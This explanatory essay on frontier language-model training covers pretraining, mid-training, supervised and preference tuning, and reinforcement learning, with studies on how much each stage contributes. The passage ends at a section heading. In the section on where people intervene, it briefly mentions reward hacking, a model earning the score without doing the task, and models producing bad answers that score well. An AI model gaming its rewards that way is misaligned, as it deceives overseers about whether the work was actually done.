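# How Much of a Frontier AI Model Comes from Post-Training and Human Oversight

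## The stages of training and the points where people intervene

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It calculates these probabilities using numbers called weights, or parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, and some have more than a trillion. Training means adjusting the weights, which developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) do in stages. They first train a model to predict text on trillions of tokens, then tune it on example answers, judgements about its own answers, and tasks whose results a program can check.

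Suppose a released model solves a competition math problem and explains the solution clearly. The algebra probably comes from the text it was trained on in the first stage. The habit of working step by step may come from later training, and the clear explanation may come from people who preferred clear explanations. To estimate how much each stage contributed, one has to know what goes into it and what comes out.

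### One model from start to finish

Few developers of leading models disclose their full training process, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. That is small by frontier standards, but much larger open models have gone through a similar sequence of training stages.

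In pretraining, the first stage, the team trained the 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The weights started as random numbers. After about 44 days of training on up to 1,024 processors, they encoded broad knowledge of language, facts and code.

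Developers track progress at this stage with log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss: the average negative log probability that a model gives to the true next token, in text kept out of its training. Lower is better. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". With invented probabilities, and one token per word, it runs as follows:

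| Text so far | True next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.20 | 1.609 |

The three values add up to 4.605, so the log-perplexity is 4.605 ÷ 3, or 1.535. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of about 4.6, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. A better model might give "chocolate" a probability of 0.40, which would lower the log-perplexity to 1.304.

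In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes this number as a shared yardstick for developers. It has limits, some of which he lists. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its log-perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi adds that the value depends on the test text and how software splits text into tokens, so two companies' figures are hard to compare.

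Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on selected data. Ettinger and colleagues ran it twice in parallel, each time on 100 billion tokens with a large share of mathematics, code and question answering, and merged the results. They then trained on another 100 billion tokens that included many long documents, so that the model could take in up to 65,000 tokens at once. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi's model team describes training on general text up to 22 trillion tokens, then on more code and about 5% synthetic reasoning data up to 26 trillion, and then on longer documents up to 27 trillion.

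The result is the base model, which has not yet been tuned to act as an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into mid-training to prepare the model for later training. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models went further with the 375-billion-parameter open model described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), adding records of models using tools to carry out tasks. A recent base model has therefore already seen a good deal of assistant-like text, and comparing it with the finished product will miss the effect of whatever the developers moved forward into mid-training.

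A base model can still be awkward to talk to. O'Reilly Radar gives the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. If a user asked why people like golden retrievers, GPT-3 might have continued with the same question about poodles and a headline about adopting a dog, because on many web pages one question follows another. A tuned assistant would typically answer that the dogs are affectionate, patient and good with families. GPT-3 could produce that answer too if the user first typed a few sample questions with their answers. But this method was fragile, and one extra space at the end of the prompt could make the model repeat a single word.

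Post-training is everything that developers do to the weights after the base model exists. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, traces the term to OpenAI, which brought it into wide use with GPT-4 in 2023. Post-training usually begins with supervised tuning, in which the model trains on prompts paired with good answers and learns to imitate those answers, again one token at a time. For Olmo 3 Think, the version built for reasoning, many of the examples were synthetic and contained long stretches of reasoning before the answer. After supervised tuning, the model responds to a question by answering it in the form that the examples share.

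Preference tuning trains the model on pairs of answers, adjusting its weights to favour the better answer in each pair. One method first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer a judge would prefer, then tunes the language model to score well with it. Ettinger and colleagues used a simpler method, direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. They found that it improved reasoning beyond what supervised tuning alone had achieved, so this stage affects more than tone.

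In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts and receives a score, with no example answer to copy. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces the idea with a thermostat that at first switches the heating on and off at random. Whenever an action brings the room closer to the target temperature, the thermostat receives a reward, and rewarded actions become more frequent. After many rounds, it heats the room when it is cold and stops when it is warm, though nobody gave it that rule. A language model starts out much better, since pretraining and tuning have already made many of its attempts sensible. Its action is normally a complete answer, which is scored as a whole. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because unrestrained training for a higher score can produce bad answers that score well.

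In reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards, the score comes from a program or a fixed rule. The program may compare a final number with the known solution or run software against tests. Longer tasks need an environment, which combines the task with its tools, data and grader. The K2 Team's environments included a sandbox for running code, a search engine and a simulated user. The final RL run for Olmo 3 Think took about five days. The Olmo team later continued it for another 21 days on 224 processors and obtained a stronger model, Olmo 3.1 Think.

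Two further layers do not change the model's weights. A system prompt contains instructions that the developer places before the user's message. A harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions while it works. In Raschka's shorthand, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge and the harness lets it apply it. The layers depend on each other. The K2 Team discovered late in development that its model performed poorly with unfamiliar harness formats, and ran a final round of supervised tuning to address this.

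### What a model can do and what it tends to do

GPT-3's trouble with golden retrievers was in its behaviour, meaning what a model tends to do in ordinary use. The sample questions showed that its capability, meaning what it can do under suitable conditions, was sufficient. Olmo 3 illustrates the same distinction. Ettinger and colleagues tuned one base model into both Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which replies briefly and directly. A user would notice the difference within a minute, even though the two models had identical pretraining.

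O'Reilly Radar uses roughly this division to trace faults. A wrong answer about history usually comes from pretraining data, while a condescending tone, an unreasonable refusal or a failure to use an available tool comes from post-training. Developers do not have to fix a fault at the stage that caused it. They can address weak historical knowledge by tuning the model to search before it answers or to admit uncertainty. Supervised tuning on a new subject can also add facts missing from pretraining.

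The division is hard to apply to reasoning. Working through a problem before answering is a tendency that post-training can instil, but a model with that tendency solves problems it would otherwise get wrong, so in practice it can do more. Pachocki regards this as elicitation, in which later techniques make capabilities created in pretraining appear more reliably. The other possibility is capability creation, in which training gives the model an ability that it did not have before in any usable form. The golden retriever example supports Pachocki's reading for question answering. It provides little evidence about hard mathematics or week-long programming tasks, where a few sample questions in the prompt would not help a base model much.

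### Where people intervene

Each of these stages needs people, even where most of the data is synthetic. People make decisions or supply material at six main points.

- They choose the data. Developers often discard 90% or more of the text they collect for pretraining, according to O'Reilly Radar, and someone has to decide on what grounds. The K2 Team picked its mixture by predicting how each candidate would score at full scale, and ended up with more web text as a result.
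- They write examples for supervised tuning. OpenAI's early tuned models relied mainly on human-written answers. In later recipes, models write most of the examples, and people design the prompts and filter the output.
- They rank answers. Their comparisons train reward models, or feed directly into preference tuning. Here too another model can stand in for the human judge.
- They build graded tasks. Somebody must decide what counts as success and write the check, and any gap in the check is a gap that training can exploit. The K2 Team audited its models for reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the task.
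- They test the model adversarially, by trying to provoke harmful, false or unauthorised behaviour before users do. What they find can lead to more training, to a changed system prompt, or to a separate filter that screens requests.
- They decide on release: which of many candidate versions to ship, to whom, with what safeguards, and whether to ship at all.

Counting hours or data points gives a poor estimate of how much people contributed to a model. Writing a thousand example answers takes many hours, but a decision to drop a data source or reject a candidate model takes one meeting and may matter more.

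### How the recipe has changed

Lambert's textbook uses OpenAI's InstructGPT to set out the three steps of post-training in 2022: supervised tuning on roughly 10,000 examples, training a reward model on human comparisons, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. By 2024, open recipes such as Tülu 3 used about a million examples and a similar number of preference pairs, and added a small round of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, made large-scale reinforcement learning the centre of the process. In 2026 several developers split the work among specialist models. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes the pattern. The model first goes through general supervised tuning, then separate teacher models are trained for separate domains, and finally the teachers' skills are combined in a single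 student by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or token probabilities of others. DeepSeek adopted a similar design in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and training of the smaller open model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) also ends with distillation from several teachers. The K2 Team instead combined the weights of five specialists directly, which took a few minutes. Lambert stresses that laboratories are far from agreeing on the newest recipe.

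### What "how much" can mean

How much each stage contributes depends on what one counts, and one possible measure is computing effort. Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days to train, with about 47 spent on the base model and nine on post-training. The proportions are different at the largest developers. In his 2026 talk, Lambert shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which post-training takes 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute by the end of that year, and pretraining takes 7%.

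Another measure is the gain in test scores, which varies by test. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scored 43.8%, and the tuned model, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 96.2%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice examination across many academic subjects, the base model scored between 71% and 84% depending on the subject group, and the tuned model scored 86% overall. The base and tuned figures come from different test suites, so the exact gaps are not reliable, but post-training evidently improved scores far more on competition mathematics than on the academic examination.

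A training stage that takes little compute can change a model's behaviour in ways that are obvious to every user. For Olmo 3 Think, a full set of trial runs in preference tuning took about 18 hours, with each run using 64 processors. Ettinger and colleagues used the same kind of tuning to keep Olmo 3 Instruct's answers short.

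## What pretraining supplies

By the time post-training starts, a base model has learned many facts and skills that nobody specifically decided to teach it. Developers choose the text, but they train the model only to predict the next token, and many different facts and skills help with that.

To do well at predicting the word after "The capital of Burkina Faso is", a model must somehow store the name Ouagadougou in its weights. There are far more possible sums than a model could memorise, so weights that carry out something like addition predict better than weights that hold a list of answers. In a computer program, the next token may depend on a variable defined forty lines earlier, so predicting it well requires keeping track of that variable.

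Pachocki uses "compressor" and "predictor" interchangeably, and the two are mathematically equivalent. When a program compresses a document using a model's predictions, a token to which the model gave a probability of one half takes up one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes up ten. The file gets smaller as the model learns more regularities.

Models learn facts unevenly in pretraining. One fact may appear on thousands of web pages and another only in a single specialist manual, so the first has far more chances to affect the weights. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) describes learning new facts from small specialised collections after pretraining as highly inefficient. He proposes expanding a small collection into a large, varied body of synthetic text, so that the model trains on the same material in many forms.

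*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) derives a similar unevenness in a much simpler setting, where a small model has to infer the coefficients of a linear equation from examples in its prompt. The pretrained model's errors are largest on kinds of input that the pretraining data barely covered. Pretraining on a balanced mixture of data can also give the model abilities that become visible only after later training. Because the result is about regression problems, it shows that such hidden abilities are possible but does not measure how many a language model has.

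A base model can have trouble producing knowledge that its training data covers well. It continues text as the people who wrote that data might have, including students who made mistakes and forum users who guessed. Given a difficult equation, it spreads its probability over correct solutions, common errors and off-topic replies. It might produce a correct solution once in fifty attempts, so it can solve the equation, but not reliably.

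### Pachocki's argument and OpenAI's numbers

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published Jakub Pachocki's case for treating the pretrained predictor as the source of a model's intelligence. In his simplified account, a developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on a large dataset, and then uses prompting, tuning or reinforcement learning to draw out what the model can already do. He accepts that newer methods blur the line between phases, but still distinguishes creating hard-to-predict abilities from eliciting them later. He put the point less sharply in 2025. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence*, he doubts whether pretraining and reinforcement learning should count as separate stages, since reasoning models are rooted in what they learned in pretraining.

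His main evidence is a series of log-perplexity measurements for OpenAI's base models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI keeps out of training. Pachocki attaches abilities to three of the values:

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
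|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solving open problems in mathematics |

The typical probability assigned to the actual next token rose from about 37% to 47%.

The difference of 0.23 per token adds up to 23 over 100 tokens. Since e to the power of 23 is about ten billion, the later model assigns a typical 100-token stretch of this code about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 did. Much of any program consists of brackets, indentation and repeated names, which GPT-3.5 presumably already predicted well, so most of the improvement probably came on tokens that depend on what the program is meant to do.

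OpenAI's researchers had been giving their models open mathematics problems for more than a year. Pachocki reports that a series of groundbreaking results began when they upgraded to the model with a log-perplexity of 0.76. The timing suggests that the better base model helped, but the system that solved the problems had presumably also received newer post-training, and Pachocki does not compare it with an older base model given the same post-training. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that everything about these models improves over time, so lower log-perplexity and better mathematics would appear together even if one did not cause the other.

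The metric also does not predict which abilities will appear. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known beforehand what would emerge at 0.91 or 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, soon announced that MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819, or a perplexity of 2.27, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. Suleyman places it in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had let Microsoft use its test set, and both companies split text into tokens in the same way, which avoids the usual difficulties of comparing perplexities. It would also be useful to compare the finished products. If they differ in quality even though their base models predict equally well, the later stages are the most likely cause.

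### The flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

One part of OpenAI's graph fits Pachocki's account badly. Mowshowitz points out that log-perplexity hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Yet the finished models rose from 125.8 to 153.8 on the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. If the two base models were about equally good at prediction, most of those 28 points must have come from something other than better prediction. Mowshowitz concludes that, with the exception of GPT-4.5, which was a larger model, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

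This is a good reason not to use log-perplexity as a measure of overall progress, and Pachocki's caveat about step-by-step reasoning supports it. But the flat stretch is a weaker objection to his claim about where ability originates. He argues that GPT-4 could already make productive use of step-by-step reasoning, and that this is why OpenAI developed reasoning models. On that view, the 28 points show how much ability could be drawn out of a base model of GPT-4's quality. The graph is equally consistent with the view that reinforcement learning built new abilities during those years.

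The scales also make it impossible to convert a 28-point rise in the Epoch index and a small fall in prediction loss into a percentage share for each stage. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* likens the index to an IQ score, where the distance between two values depends on modelling assumptions. It treats prediction loss as more like reaction time, which is related to human intelligence, but not linearly.

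Some of the code is impossible to predict, because a programmer could reasonably have chosen another name or another order, so no model can reach a log-perplexity of zero. Nobody knows the lowest achievable value. If it were 0.60, GPT-4 would have been 0.31 above it and the model at 0.76 would be 0.16 above it. About half of the avoidable error would have disappeared, although log-perplexity fell by only 16%. Pachocki expects small improvements near the minimum to correspond to large gains in ability.

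The scores on the graph may also not be comparable across models. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph does not correct for a new tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token would carry more of the content and be harder to predict, and a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 1.01 instead of 0.91. A real improvement in pretraining could therefore look like a flat line. Suleyman suggests that companies report bits per byte, which avoids this problem by measuring the error against the length of the raw text.

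Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits the test set is small. It also contains only code. Pachocki calls code prediction a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. This caution applies less strongly to later models, but a developer who adds more code to the training data will still probably get a better score on code without an equal gain in history or medicine. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

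Whatever caused the flat stretch, Mowshowitz sees pretraining improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a very large fall in log-perplexity by GPT-6.2 and a further fall for an unreleased model. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automated research. A change of tokenizer at GPT-4o would not explain this improvement.

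In Lee's December 2024 interview, *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, the hosts discuss a recent lecture in which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that the pretraining era was ending because developers had run out of internet text. OpenAI's curve would have seemed to support him for about a year. Raschka, however, reads the longer series as evidence that pretraining never reached a plateau and merely became less exciting to talk about. He would also like to see the values plotted against training compute instead of dates, because a graph by date would not show the progress if a later model matched GPT-4's score with much less compute.

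Mowshowitz is probably right that post-training and reasoning produced most of the gain between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but "almost entirely" seems too strong. The evidence does not rule out a moderate contribution from better pretraining, and the period after GPT-5.2 looks different.

### Coverage, or giving good answers a minimum chance

Log-perplexity is an average, so even when it is measured perfectly, a model can score well while giving almost no probability to the answers that matter for post-training. Veličković (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, warns against using log-perplexity to pick the more accurate of two models. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure meant to capture what the average misses.

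Best-of-N is a simple procedure in which a model answers the same prompt N times and a grader picks the best answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, 100 attempts will include at least one correct answer about 63% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, they will include one only about 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has a similar problem, since there is nothing to reward until the model produces a success.

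Coverage makes this precise by comparing the model with a reference source of good answers. Let π be the reference, let π̂ be the pretrained model, and draw a prompt x and an answer y from the reference. The coverage profile is

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = Pr[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ].

Coverage is the share of cases in which the model gives the reference answer a probability at least N times lower than the reference does. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Log-perplexity depends on the average shortfall, while coverage measures how often the shortfall is too large for N attempts to overcome.

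The two measures can rank models differently, as an invented example shows. Model A gives every good answer one tenth of its reference probability. Model B matches the reference on 90% of prompts, but on the other 10% it makes good answers about 22,000 times less probable than the reference does. The average logarithm of the shortfall is 2.3 for model A and 1.0 for model B, so model B looks better on the usual measure. With N set to 100, however, model A has no failures and model B fails on 10% of prompts. A developer planning a long run of reinforcement learning might reasonably prefer model A.

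Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to work. They also show that ordinary next-token prediction tends to improve coverage, and can do so faster than it improves the average loss. This helps explain how pretraining can prepare a model for long answers. Prediction errors accumulate with the length of an answer, and a bound based only on the average error would imply that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with length. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the accumulated error grew in proportion to length, but coverage did not get worse. In another run, the average error kept falling while coverage deteriorated for part of the training, so a developer who always saved the version with the lowest loss would have missed better starting points.

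The theory helps only if the pretraining data contains good answers for the task. Suppose the data source produces a correct answer 10% of the time, and the model fails to cover the source in 1% of cases at the relevant setting. The failure rate on the task can then be ten times as high, or 10%, because all the missing cases might be among the correct answers.

This result has two limits when applied to frontier models. Developers can't calculate coverage exactly in ordinary pretraining because the true probabilities of the source text are unknown, so they have to use substitutes. The proof also concerns only Best-of-N. For reinforcement learning, where the theory is less settled, Chen and colleagues say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

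### Predicting post-training from the base model

If coverage matters, it should be possible to predict from a base model what reinforcement learning will do for it. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tries this with two measurements. Full-solution support is how often the model already produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how reliably it carries out each step when the prompt specifies the step and supplies everything needed for it.

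A model with high values on both is in what Qu calls the amplification regime, where RL makes existing solutions more frequent. A model that can do every step but rarely completes a solution is composition-limited. It may benefit from worked examples that combine steps, or from RL if it sometimes succeeds. A model that rarely completes a solution and can't do some of the steps is acquisition-limited, and probably needs more supervised training or mid-training first.

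Qu's test uses two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. Operation G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, so 82134 becomes 12134. Each test problem combines two to four operations and includes both F and G. Qu gave three small language models different amounts of supervised training on these operations, measured them on 150 new problems with 64 attempts each, and then applied identical RL. The table gives the success rate on a single attempt before and after RL:

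| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
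| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

All three models that had learned F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a single combined problem before RL. Two of them never improved during RL, but adding a hundred combined examples allowed both to improve.

Full-solution support was the better predictor of whether RL would help. Predicting that RL would help if the model had solved at least one of the 150 problems before RL was correct for 17 of the 18 trained models. A rule based only on whether the model could perform both operations was correct for 13.

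The first rule failed only for Gemma trained on F and G separately, which rose from no successes to 47.6%. Qu found the explanation in the training logs, which showed that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before RL. Those rare successes gave RL something to reinforce, but none appeared in the separate set of 150 problems. A developer who relied on that set would have rejected a model that RL could improve considerably.

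The other awkward result came from the three models trained on F and then on 300 combined examples. They scored close to zero when asked to perform G by itself, which should have meant that they lacked a necessary skill. Yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions, and RL improved all three. Evidently a model can have a skill in one context and fail a direct test of it. Qu accepts that the experiment does not show that measuring primitives improves predictions over measuring full solutions alone. The models are also very small, and a proof or a large program does not divide into two agreed operations.

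### What mid-training adds

In Qu's experiment, training on a few hundred worked examples could make RL effective on a model it had previously failed to improve. Mid-training similarly prepares models for RL, but at a larger scale. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) studied its effect in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They generated all the training data themselves and knew exactly what each model had been trained on, conditions that no frontier developer could reproduce.

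The models had 100 million parameters and trained on synthetic arithmetic word problems about subjects such as zoo animals or schoolteachers. Problems with more arithmetic operations were harder. Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Problems with 11 to 14 were at the limit of what the base model could do, and it almost never solved problems with 15 to 20. An answer counted as correct only if every reasoning step was also correct.

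In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the pretraining data. They pretrained the model on problems of every difficulty in one kind of story, plus a small share of very simple problems in another kind, and then used RL on both. When the second kind made up none of the pretraining data, or 0.1% of it, RL failed to carry the model's reasoning over to those stories. At 1%, the model went on to solve problems of up to 20 operations in them. Pretraining had to include some examples of the second kind, but they could all be simple. The exact threshold is specific to this artificial setup and is little guide to how much medical or legal text a frontier model needs.

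Zhang and colleagues tested mid-training by dividing a fixed amount of compute between RL and mid-training on worked solutions. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. By their accounting, six RL attempts at one problem use as much compute as mid-training on about 20,500 tokens.

The best split between mid-training and RL depended on the goal. For problems at the edge of the model's ability, using most of the budget for mid-training and 20% for RL gave the highest success rate on a single attempt. For the hardest problems, which neither stage had included, using 80% for RL worked better. Combining the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8% on these problems. This fits the coverage account, since imitating worked solutions makes correct ones more probable and so gives RL more successes to reinforce.

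The comparison favours mid-training in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues could generate at will the complete worked solutions it requires. No such solution exists for an unsolved problem in mathematics, but RL needs only a way to check the answer.

Similar effects appear to occur in larger models. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that Alibaba's Qwen models respond much better to RL than Meta's Llama models do, and that mid-training Llama on structured reasoning data largely closes the gap. A comparison of the two families that began at the RL stage would credit RL with a difference that developers had created earlier. Pachocki's division between a pretrained source of intelligence and its later elicitation has the same problem, because developers designed some of what "pretraining" supplies for the later stages.

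## Supervised tuning on example answers

Supervised tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but developers usually count only the errors on the example answer. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, write the objective as

L(θ) = E[ −Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t of the example answer, and y_<t is the part of the answer before it. π_θ is the probability the model assigns with its current weights θ. The sum runs over the tokens of one answer, and E averages over the examples.

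Take the prompt "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?" and the target answer "The capital is Ouagadougou". The model reads the prompt, but its predictions of the prompt's own words do not count. With invented probabilities for a base model, and one token per word, the loss on the answer is:

| Answer token | Probability from the base model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| capital | 0.60 | 0.511 |
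| is | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Ouagadougou | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| (marker that ends the answer) | 0.02 | 3.912 |

The total is 7.747, and almost 90% of it comes from the opening word and the end marker. The model already gives the city a high probability. It gives the opening word a low one because another quiz question might come next, and the end marker a low one because web pages rarely stop after four words. Training changes these two predictions most because it pushes up a token's score in proportion to one minus the token's probability.

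This is why imitation teaches format and tone quickly. An example about cooking and one about tax law share no facts, but in both the helpful answer begins directly and ends when it is complete. A thousand examples can all show that pattern, while a particular fact, such as Ouagadougou being the capital of Burkina Faso, may appear in only one of them.

The same formula can also pass on an ability that the examples contain, but imitation gives the model no way to discover a behaviour that is absent from them. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) note that the formula does not specify where the answers come from. A person may have written them, or a stronger model may have found them after a long search. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a limited number of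 attempts. By their criterion, tuning creates a capability only if it enlarges this set.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper led by Meta researchers, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which style of text to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for tuning.

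"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model tuned on 1,000 examples. The researchers took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200. Crowd workers compared the tuned model, called LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts and judged its answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003. LIMA also did better than a same-sized model tuned on 52,000 examples.

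These percentages include ties, so LIMA still lost to GPT-4 in most comparisons. The prompts were mostly requests for advice, explanations and creative writing, where good organisation makes an answer much better. Zhou and colleagues also found that perplexity did not correlate with the quality of the answers, and they chose the final version by inspecting outputs on 50 development prompts.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared a tuned model with its base model token by token. They had the tuned model, Llama-2-chat, answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the tuned model's token. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic,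 such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". Words that conveyed facts mostly appeared where the two models agreed.

The comparison understates the effect of a few changed tokens, because the base model always continues from text that the tuned model has already written. Two models can agree on nearly every token and still differ greatly in how often they reach the right answer. In a 300-token solution to a math problem, 7.8% of positions is about 23 tokens, and one of them might determine the method. If a solution depends on 20 such choices, a model that makes each one correctly 90% of the time completes the solution in about 12% of attempts, and a model that makes each one correctly 99% of the time completes it in about 82%.

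Lin and colleagues got better evidence from a method that involves no tuning. They put a system prompt and three carefully styled example answers before each question. The base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B then matched or surpassed the tuned versions on 1,000 varied instructions. Since the weights never changed, whatever the prompt brought out was already in the base model.

### Copying a stronger model's style

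At about the same time, many developers were tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reporting that the results nearly equalled ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Crowd workers rated about 70% of their best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the scores were very different:

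| Tuning data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad collection made the models sound more like ChatGPT but less accurate. The share of their answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and crowd workers without specialist knowledge often missed the errors.

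Some of the drop may come from scoring, since Natural Questions requires short, exact answers and the conversations taught the models to give long ones. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged a tension between the conversational data and the tests. About 6,000 targeted examples, by contrast, closed seven points of the eleven-point gap between the 13-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT. Those examples may have supplied facts, taught the short format, or both. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that better base models would help more than further imitation. They also repeated a warning from earlier work that tuning a model on facts it does not know may teach it to guess.

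### Gains that continue after the format is learned

LIMA's evidence was largely people's preferences between answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, 2024) instead used tasks with right and wrong answers. They tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy (P) grew roughly as a power of the number of examples (D), P ∝ D^(1/b), where b depends on the task and model. If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. Models that started better at a task stayed better at every amount of data.

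They also tuned one version of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 math problems, then tested both on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% and the math version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two versions' answers to these problems, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the math version 0.24% of the time. A preference test of the kind that supported the superficial alignment hypothesis can therefore miss a threefold difference in accuracy.

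Training on about 100 examples fixed most of the formatting mistakes, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as the number of examples grew to the full 7,500.

This is good evidence against the claim that a few examples are enough. It is weaker evidence that tuning creates ability, because Raghavendra and colleagues measured accuracy on a single attempt. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts will score higher when tuning makes the correct method routine, even if it learns nothing new. One of their results appears to be an example of this. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after the base model's training cutoff, and the base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After tuning on multi-step questions that contained no newer information, it answered 32% correctly. The tuned model must have made better use of what it already had,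 or guessed better.

### A thousand reasoning traces or 800,000

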